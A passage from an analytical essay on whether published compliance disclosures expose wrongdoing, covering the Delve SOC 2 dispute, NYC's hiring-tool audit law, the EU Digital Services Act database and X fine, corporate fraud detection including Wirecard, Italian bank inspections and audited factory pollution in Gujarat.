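The account is partly self-critical, which makes parts of it more believable. DeepDelver's company used its trust page to win business. It also adopted security policies that staff knew were inaccurate but had no time to rewrite. A client that now regrets this has a motive to blame its supplier. Still, the page would have misled the client's own customers most, because they had no login that would have let them discover the page was ready-made.

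### Delve's answer

Delve denies faking evidence and says it does not sign audit reports or certifications. It says it helps clients organise their evidence, and that independent, licensed firms then reach their own conclusions. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve explains the similar wording by saying that most compliance software uses a fixed set of controls based on common standards, so some overlap is normal. Delve also says that its templates are only starting points and that clients are responsible for correcting them.

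Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He said the posts mixed fabrication, selective screenshots and figures without context, and left out more than 600 automated tests. He apologised to customers and admitted that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said the company would remove audit firms that did not meet its standards, stop all automation that interacted with audits, and offer every active customer a free second audit.

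Both sides could be partly right. The documents might be genuine and still have been taken dishonestly, and Kaushik's statement includes a screenshot that he says shows the attacker copying Delve's real audit-tracking spreadsheet. The reforms also fit either account, because a company that had written its auditors' conclusions would need to stop, and an innocent company with worried customers might make the same promises.

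Similar wording is weak evidence by itself. Two small software companies that store their data with the same cloud provider will have many of the same controls, and an auditor may reasonably describe them in the same words. Identical risks, sample sizes and tests across hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the standards for SOC 2 work, takes a similar position. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (May 2026) says that audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures break professional standards when they ignore each client's risks. The article does not mention Delve.

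The same guidance tells accountants who review other firms' work that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as an unreasonably fast audit, they may need to compare several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm. A buyer can't make that comparison because she normally sees only one vendor's report, which might look careful on its own. The leak was unusual because it let people outside the audit firms read hundreds of reports side by side.

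### What investors and accountants have done

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. An investor can drop a company because it believes the allegations or just because it dislikes the publicity, so the split is poor evidence of whether the allegations are true.

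The AICPA has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of an unnamed compliance vendor. It says it will act against members if it finds that they did not follow professional standards, and that it refers unlicensed firms to state regulators. The notice announces no finding. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, stressed that the allegations were unproven.

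The profession has tightened some of its checks. From June 2026, AICPA staff planned to make early contact with reviewers who were due to examine firms that do SOC 2 work, and help them choose which audits to inspect. Journal of Accountancy also reports that the AICPA has proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January. If the allegations are true, new criteria would not help much, because the complaint is that nobody checked against the existing criteria.

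Some customers may have had good security all along. The day after the allegations appeared, Scape, which had used Delve, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That could well be true, but a worthless report is no more useful when the company is secure, and readers of Scape's statement again have only the company's word.

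The free second audits could settle much of the dispute if Delve published how many of them confirmed the original reports, which would give outsiders something close to a back-check. Delve has offered to put customers in touch with the new auditors, but the test would be stronger if someone else chose them.

Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* says the alleged conduct is probably not normal in the industry. Its greater concern is that buyers may accept a SOC 2 report without checking what it covered or how the auditor did the work, and may prefer a vendor that got certified quickly.

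### How the two cases differ

| | Meta's Ad Library | Delve's trust pages |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders saw | Real adverts that matched a search | A list of security measures, with an audit report behind it |
| The complaint | Staff had cleaned up the searches that regulators were likely to make | Nobody had done much of the work or checked it properly |
| The company's answer | The scams also disappeared from the platforms | Independent auditors issued the reports, and the templates were only starting points |
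| State of the evidence | Internal documents describe the practice, and Meta disputes what it means | Anonymous allegations and leaked reports, which Delve disputes |
| Who exposed it | Reuters journalists who had obtained internal documents | Clients who compared their experience with the leaked reports |

The problem in the Ad Library case was sampling. Each advert in the results was a true record, and a regulator would be misled only if she took the results as typical. More records, or a random selection, would have given her a more accurate picture.

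In Delve's case, the question is whether the recorded work was actually done. If the allegations are correct, adding more ticks to a trust page would only have added more false ones, and checking a random sample of ticks would not have helped. A buyer would have had to ask for something that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as the name of the firm that ran the penetration test and a list of what it found. The buyer could then have called the firm to confirm those details.

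Burnat and Davidson's auditor would have struggled with either company. Her rule compares a report with the truth, so it works only if someone independent has already measured the truth. Regulators could measure Meta's problem only through the company's own search box. The auditor's signature was supposed to be the independent measurement for Delve, but whether it was independent is disputed.

Supporters of published monitoring expect the fear of lawsuits to deter firms from publishing misleading displays, but the legal response to Meta came mainly after press reports. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam adverts in December 2025, citing Reuters' reporting. Meta disputes the lawsuit's claims. Two US senators cited the same reporting when they called for federal investigations. The European Commission had also asked Meta for information about scam adverts. Nobody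 seems to have been able to bring a case based only on results from Meta's Ad Library, although it was easy to search, unlike the advert repository for which the Commission penalised X.

Two scandals are a biased sample, and Meta's documents contain evidence that a display can reveal problems. In 2024, before the tactic spread, its policy staff complained that regulators would open the library and show them "multiple similar scam ads". Searching for a phrase such as "guaranteed profit" was enough to find such ads. Managers proposed removing keyword search from the library, but Meta kept it because they worried about regulators' reaction.

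## What mandatory algorithm audits and platform reports have revealed

New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, on online platforms, give companies less choice about what they publish. Companies have published under both laws since 2023, so outsiders have had time to check some of the results.

### Which hiring tools the New York law covers

Since July 2023, an employer in New York City may use an automated tool to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation, but not software that only transcribes an interview.

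The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, defined narrowly. A tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a weighted average of two marks out of ten, with 51% of the weight on a recruiter's rating and 49% on the tool's score. The recruiter's rating counts for more, so the employer can argue that the law does not apply. But if the recruiter gives everyone a 7 or an 8, any two applicants whose tool scores differ by at least two points will be ranked in the order of those scores. A competitor that gives the same tool 51% of the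 weight must publish an audit.

### What the employer must publish

The auditor can't have helped to build or run the tool, and during the audit she can't work for the employer or vendor or hold a financial interest in either. She calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women. The employer posts these in the jobs section of its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool. The figures must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool, and can do so by email.

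DCWP does not require separate figures for each site, so the employer with the two sites could publish only the combined 0.89 and still comply fully.

DCWP's rule also includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 14 of the 23 impact ratios are below 0.8. The lowest is 0.33, for Asian women, though the groups are tiny and this one has only 12 people. The rule has no pass mark, so an employer could publish those results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

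### Searching for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. Their search, described in *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), covered a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from those that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

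They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The study doesn't show that the roughly 95% of employers with no audit found on their websites were breaking the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit but not published it, or posted it somewhere hard to find. Missing notices may have gone to applicants by email. Some of these employers are breaking the law, but an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

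The compliance rate depends on how many employers the law covers, which is unknown. Fourteen audits would mean 93% compliance if 15 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but only 9% if 150 did. Asking the employers didn't help much, because 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

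Even a determined applicant would struggle to use what employers did post. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Employers had mixed audits in with privacy notices, diversity statements and pay reports. The search took place only a few months after the law came into force, and the sample leans towards professional jobs, so practice may differ now or in other kinds of work.

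### The audits that employers keep back

The published audits looked reassuring because only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues counted were below 0.8. But auditors had used the 2% exclusion to leave out about a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Auditors interviewed for a companion study, however, said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have a ratio below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken its audit down before their search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer when the researchers asked.

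An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise keeping a bad audit private. A low ratio might help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue. The city's penalty, by contrast, is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. Wright and colleagues made this argument before the Justice Department's opinion weakened the threat of a federal lawsuit.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every figure is accurate. Suppose that 50 of 100 audits contain a ratio below 0.8, and that employers publish only one of those 50 but 20 of the others. The public then sees 21 audits, only one of which reports a low ratio, and cannot tell from them that half of all the audits found one.

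### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

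If all 17 possible violations are real, DCWP caught at most one of them. The argument for published monitoring holds if even a few readers are careful, but DCWP, which had a legal duty to check these audits, was not. DLA Piper reports that when DCWP assessed possible violations, it used neither its formal review workbook nor the help available from the city's technology office.

Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. An employer that had posted a flawed audit therefore risked a review, while one that had posted nothing wasn't on the lists.

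The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to find everyone else. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's hotline, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take her complaint to the employer. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that used a tool without giving the required notice. But an applicant who never received a notice often won't know that a tool was used.

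In June 2025, the commissioner had told the City Council that her department had not received a significant number of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, that the city had given it no new resources to fill that gap, and that it was taking an "education-first approach". The lack of resources excuses some of what went wrong. But given what happened to the test calls, the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

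Wright and colleagues had attributed part of the problem to the law, which they said gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law did allow DCWP to look for violations on its own initiative, but that the department rarely did.

### What the city has done since

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. These steps would have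 been the most direct ways to learn how many employers are breaking the law.

The department has changed considerably since then. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. It lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council has also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees, in one of the *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026).

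All this makes a proper review of employers' websites more likely, but it shows only capacity and intent. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still told employers that compliance could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the recommendations.

### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act gives companies much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, names the platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and these face the strictest duties. A platform can challenge its designation in court, but the list of designated platforms is public.

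When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. The database now holds billions of records, each listing the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground for it, and whether the platform used automation.

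A record does not include the post itself, so a reader can't judge whether the platform was right to remove it. The database also omits posts that the platform decided to leave up. A researcher can therefore use it to study how a platform says it moderates, but not to measure how much harmful material the platform missed.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the companies' separate transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, found that X's records showed no use of automation. However, X's transparency report described software that detects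 violations automatically.

People without inside access can still compare two accounts from the same company. If the accounts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Agreement proves much less, because a company can copy the same error into both.

Differences between platforms are harder to interpret. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok might be stricter, its users might break more rules, or the two companies might count decisions differently. The Commission's reporting form caused some of the difficulty. Trujillo and colleagues thought its structure did not fully suit what platforms had to report. Platforms also commonly removed content for falling outside the "scope of the platform service", a reason too vague for readers to learn much from.

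The Commission has since written common templates for the platforms' reports, and companies had to start collecting data for them in July 2025. The templates should make the reports easier to compare, but they don't ensure that the figures are accurate.

### The yearly audits

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The company chooses the auditor, but the Act bars a firm that has recently sold it other services related to the subject of the audit, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the verdict is "positive", the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must then publish the audit and its response, though it may remove confidential material from the public version.

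A platform therefore can't lawfully commission an audit and withhold a bad result, as some New York employers appear to have done. It must also disclose more than a visitor to a vendor's trust page normally sees.

In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, published before the first audit reports, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned that traditional audit firms would bring their own standard methods. Tight timetables and layers of subcontractors might then squeeze out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. They based this prediction on the law and the audit industry, and it resembles Power's account of how auditors make things auditable, but auditors might instead improve with practice.

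The audits played no visible part in starting the best-known case under the Act. The Commission announced its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, several months before the first audit reports came out.

### The decision on X

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. One of the three breaches concerned X's repository of adverts. X must keep each advert there until a year after it last ran, with a record of what it said, who paid for it, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. The Commission found that the repository left out important information, such as the content of adverts and the legal entity paying for them. Long delays also made it hard to use.

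X also obstructed researchers who were entitled to study its public data, partly by forbidding them to collect it automatically. The third breach concerned the blue tick beside an account's name. Users had once understood the tick to mean that the company had checked who was behind the account, but X now sold it to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. Fraudulent accounts could buy it too, so the tick gave readers little reason to trust an account.

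In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, arguing that the investigation was superficial and procedurally unfair. Such cases often take years. Until the court rules, the decision is the Commission's view of the law, but outsiders could check the gaps in the repository. In 2024, Mozilla and CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online manipulation, tested the repositories of several large platforms and criticised X's in particular.

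The Commission said in May 2025 that TikTok's repository also lacked required information, and in December it accepted the company's legally binding promises to fix it. A regulator that can impose fines could thus get a repository improved without a finding of guilt.

### How much the displays revealed

Close reading of published material revealed four of the eight problems that stand out in the two regimes: the potential violations in New York's audits, the missing ratios for small groups, the contradictions in the European database and the gaps in X's repository. Evidence of the other four came mainly from other sources. Auditors said in interviews that clients had withheld results, an archived copy preserved the audit that one employer had taken down, and test calls exposed the broken complaints system. Researchers learned of X's restrictions from its terms and from trying to get data.

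An even split makes the displays look more useful than they were, because all four problems they revealed were faults in the reporting itself. The nine low impact ratios come closest to evidence of harm, but each is a reason to investigate a tool, not proof that it discriminated. Readers could not have found a case like site 2 from New York's published summaries, nor could they show from the European database alone that a platform had wrongly removed a particular post.

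Defenders can fairly reply that these laws are young. Without the database, researchers would have had no large set of records to compare with X's report, and without posted audits, the Comptroller's staff would have had nothing to reread. Wright and colleagues criticise the New York law but think it may do some good by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. That is some evidence of a change in conduct, though it doesn't show that the people who took over the decisions discriminate less than the tools did.

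The European system's problems are easier to excuse as those of a new system than New York's are. The Commission can correct a bad form or fine a company for an incomplete repository, and it has begun to do both. In New York, waiting longer won't reveal how many employers have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose, so that the law would cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the results. They also propose requiring employers to file audits in one public repository, in a consistent format.

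A Connecticut law that borrows from New York's takes effect in October 2027. It covers any tool whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, and it requires employers to tell applicants what data the tool uses and where the data came from. But as Cunningham and Witt point out, it does not require a bias audit.

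## Who uncovers false company accounts and bank reports

Companies have published accounts for much longer than employers have published bias audits, and more people check them. An outside accountant audits a listed company's accounts every year, a securities regulator can punish false reporting, and investment firms pay analysts to read the accounts. Fung and colleagues rated company accounts among the most effective disclosures they studied. Company accounts are therefore where close reading of a compulsory disclosure should be most likely to expose serious wrongdoing.

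Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, investigated who first revealed frauds at large American companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept only those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They dropped cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. After a few more exclusions, 216 cases remained, including Enron and WorldCom. Strictly, these are alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle such suits without admitting anything.

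Researchers read about 800 news articles on each corporate fraud case to find who first exposed it, which was not always the person the press celebrated. They credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with first exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. Its second column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines.

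| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists and other media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11.2% | 7.6% |

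Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to police company accounts, together found about one in six cases. Industry regulators, such as those for drugs or aviation, found nearly as many, often while looking for something else.

The figure for short sellers is the least certain. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less after the price falls, and they have good reasons to stay anonymous. Only five cases involved an openly identified short seller. Dyck and colleagues reassigned another 17 cases to short sellers because short selling of the company's shares had risen unusually high in the three months before the news broke. Some of those traders may have been acting on rumours started by someone else.

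### Access and reward

Employees see a fraud during their ordinary work, whereas a short seller has to search for it in financial reports and industry trends. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they gave more weight to the largest cases, perhaps because exposing a large enough fraud is worth the effort of searching for it.

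Financial rewards also mattered. Under a US law against defrauding the government, a person who brings forward evidence can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The law is especially relevant to healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. In three settled cases in the sample, whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless claims, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries.

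Most employees had no such reward to gain. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Auditors had inside access but little incentive to expose fraud. Half of the 16 auditors who did so lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed the fraud. Speaking up did not clearly bring them new clients either. Their access was also limited. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm as saying that an audit attests to the accuracy of the accounts "based on information that the company itself provides".

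The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after 2002, when Congress restricted the consulting work they could sell to audit clients and let independent directors choose the auditor. That fits the view that an audit depends on who controls the auditor. But auditors had also just watched Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapse, and professional standards had changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The same legislation gave employees more protection against dismissal, yet their share fell from 18% to 13%.

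### Tips about theft at work

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly surveys its members about fraud that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and external audits 2%, even though 83% of the organisations had external audits of their accounts. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

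These figures provide little evidence about false company accounts. Nine in ten cases involved stealing or misusing an employer's assets, and only 6% involved falsified financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, which could be far too small to affect the audit of a large company. Each respondent described the largest case they had recently investigated, and only 2% of respondents were external auditors. Still, the survey and the study of large companies both suggest that people who deal with an organisation every day notice things that its yearly audit misses.

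### Frauds missing from the count

A count of exposed frauds understates what auditors contribute if their main effect is deterrence. Suppose audits deter 70 of 100 would-be frauds, and ten of the other 30 come to light, one of them through an auditor. Auditors then get credit for one fraud in ten, and the 70 they prevented are left out. Studying only scandals can likewise make dashboards look worse than they are.

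Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out frauds that never happened, that directors stopped early or that nobody found. ACFE's figures hint at a benefit of audits that such a sample would miss. Organisations with external audits had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without. The difference was larger for surprise audits, at $74,000 compared with $149,000, and organisations that used them discovered fraud after eight months instead of 16. But organisations that use surprise audits are probably careful in other ways too.

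*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, all of those companies had to change auditors, while journalists, short sellers and investors examined them with unusual suspicion. The study counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when managers could not have known the scrutiny was coming.

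The calculation is a simple ratio:

share of frauds normally caught = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients.

If frauds came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, and both groups had cheated equally often, normal scrutiny would have caught at most a third of frauds. The best estimate from the real data was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Dyck and colleagues concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. On those figures, a company with no exposed fraud still has about a 7% chance of having committed it in a given year, so a clean record is only modest reassurance.

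The ratio assumes that the extra scrutiny found every fraud at Andersen's former clients, and that those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. The estimate of hidden fraud is too low if the scrutiny missed some frauds, and too high if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. However, four of those measures count misconduct that had come to light, so they also miss undetected fraud.

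Auditors seem able to find much more fraud than they usually do when they have a strong reason to look. Frauds that auditors helped to expose were more than three times as common among former Andersen clients as among other companies. The new auditors of these clients had no earlier approval to defend, and after Enron they did not want to inherit another scandal.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported fast-growing profits for years and joined the country's main share index in 2018. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, approved its accounts every year. Wirecard claimed that much of its profit came from partner companies in Asia and Dubai that processed payments on its behalf, and that the proceeds sat in bank accounts that trustees controlled.

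In 2015 the Financial Times journalist Dan McCrum began writing about figures in Wirecard's published accounts that seemed inconsistent. In 2016 a group of short sellers published a report alleging money laundering, based partly on public company registers. A lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office later passed internal documents to the newspaper, which reported on suspected forged contracts in early 2019. Its reporters also visited the addresses of Wirecard's partners in the Philippines, one of which was a retired seaman's family home. Later that year they contacted companies that internal records listed as customers of a partner in Dubai, and several had never heard of it.

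BaFin, the German financial regulator, treated Wirecard's critics as suspects. In February 2019 it banned new short positions in Wirecard shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers over possible market manipulation. BaFin had a legitimate reason to look into the short sellers' trading, since short sellers sometimes spread false stories for profit, but the allegations against Wirecard were also specific enough to check. BaFin did ask a private accounting panel to examine the company's books, and the panel reportedly gave most of the work to one person.

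Wirecard commissioned a special audit from KPMG, another large accounting firm, which reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the partner business. In June, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in cash. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about the balance. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

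Exposing Wirecard took an employee with documents, reporters who would benefit from a scoop, and traders who would profit if the shares fell. The reporters and traders had interests opposed to the company's, and the decisive evidence came from people and places it did not control. One failure doesn't show how often audits work, but this one shows that an audit opinion provides little assurance when the auditor doesn't confirm the evidence independently.

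### Bad loans that appear after an inspection

Banks report to their supervisors much more often, and in more detail, than companies report to shareholders. Italian banks send monthly figures on their lending to the Bank of Italy. A bank may still prefer not to report that a borrower can't repay, because the loss would reduce its capital. It can lend the borrower more money to cover the payments due, so that the old loan still looks healthy.

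The Bank of Italy also sends inspectors to banks' offices without warning. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) studied these visits at mutual banks, which are local and lend mostly to small and medium-sized firms. Each year the supervisor lists eligible banks, and an unpublished computer procedure picks which ones to inspect. The choice appeared unrelated to the banks' finances, so the researchers could compare inspected banks with eligible banks that were not inspected.

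Within the first quarter after an inspection, the stock of loans that a bank classified as bad rose by about 3.6%, and the money it set aside for losses rose by 3.8%. A worsening economy would have affected the uninspected banks too, so the most likely explanation is that the inspected banks had been reporting some bad loans as good.

Some reclassified loans had not been deliberately misreported, because whether a struggling firm will repay is partly a matter of judgement, and inspectors can force a bank to accept theirs. An overly pessimistic inspector would produce the same jump in the figures. Passalacqua and colleagues found that inspected banks then cut credit to the reclassified firms by about 66% and shifted new lending towards more productive ones. This is some evidence that the inspectors had identified weak borrowers, although a bank might cut off any firm an inspector had criticised.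 Inspected banks were also more likely to lose board members, and they hired more staff to monitor their own work.

The useful comparison for a compliance dashboard is between the monthly reports and the visit. The supervisor already had detailed, standardized figures from banks it could punish, but an unexpected back-check still changed what those banks reported.

### The last day of the quarter

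A surprise check also prevents a bank from preparing its balance sheet for the day. A bank that knows the reporting date can make itself look safer without misreporting anything. One common measure of safety is the leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its assets. A bank with €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets has a ratio of 4%. If it sheds €20 billion of assets for the last three days of the quarter, its ratio on the reporting date is 4 / 80, or 5%. If the rules require the average over all 90 days, the ratio is only 4.03%, so the bank gains little by shedding the assets.

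Benjamin Munyan (2015) reported this pattern in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market*, a working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. The repo market is where financial firms borrow cash, often overnight, against securities. Munyan used confidential data to show that banks from outside the United States withdrew about $170 billion from one large part of that market at the end of each quarter, roughly a tenth of that part's size. Many European banks calculated their leverage from the balance on the last day of the quarter, while American banks had to use an average, so the European banks had more to gain from briefly shrinking their balance sheets.

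The figures could be correct for the day they covered, as with the air-pollution monitors that ran one day in six. Averages make tidying up for a single reporting day much less effective, and they don't require an inspector. But they would not have exposed the Italian banks' bad loans, because a loan that a bank misclassifies every day also makes the average wrong.

### Clues in the published figures

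False accounts can still contain clues for people who investigate further. Analysts and short sellers exposed 28% of the frauds that came to light outside management, mostly using public information. McCrum's first articles on Wirecard started from oddities in its accounts, four years before he had the internal documents that made the story persuasive.

Accounting scholars have tried to automate the search for manipulated accounts. A well-known score by Messod Beneish combines ratios from a company's accounts, including one that shows whether the money customers owe is growing faster than sales. A score above a set threshold suggests that managers may have manipulated the figures. When Dyck and colleagues applied the score to large American companies for 1998 to 2000, about 60% were above the threshold. If 10% of large companies commit securities fraud, then even if the score flagged all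 of them, only about one in six flagged companies was committing fraud. An accusation based on the score alone would usually be wrong, but an investigator with time to ring the customers of only a few companies could use it to help choose which ones.

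## Pollution experiments on independent checks and public data

Researchers needed the collapse of Arthur Andersen and some strong assumptions to estimate how many false accounts auditors miss. Pollution is easier to check because a second team can sample the same chimney a few days later. Economists working in India and China have used this to test whether auditors tell the truth about factories, and whether factories pollute less when other people can see their emissions.

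### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. An auditor could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose certification for filing a false report.

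Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so it barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

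In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept her. They paid her a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random fifth of her readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, her pay also depended on how closely her readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

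Although only a fifth of the readings were back-checked, an auditor who invented one reading at each of ten plants would have had an 89% chance of having at least one invented reading checked.

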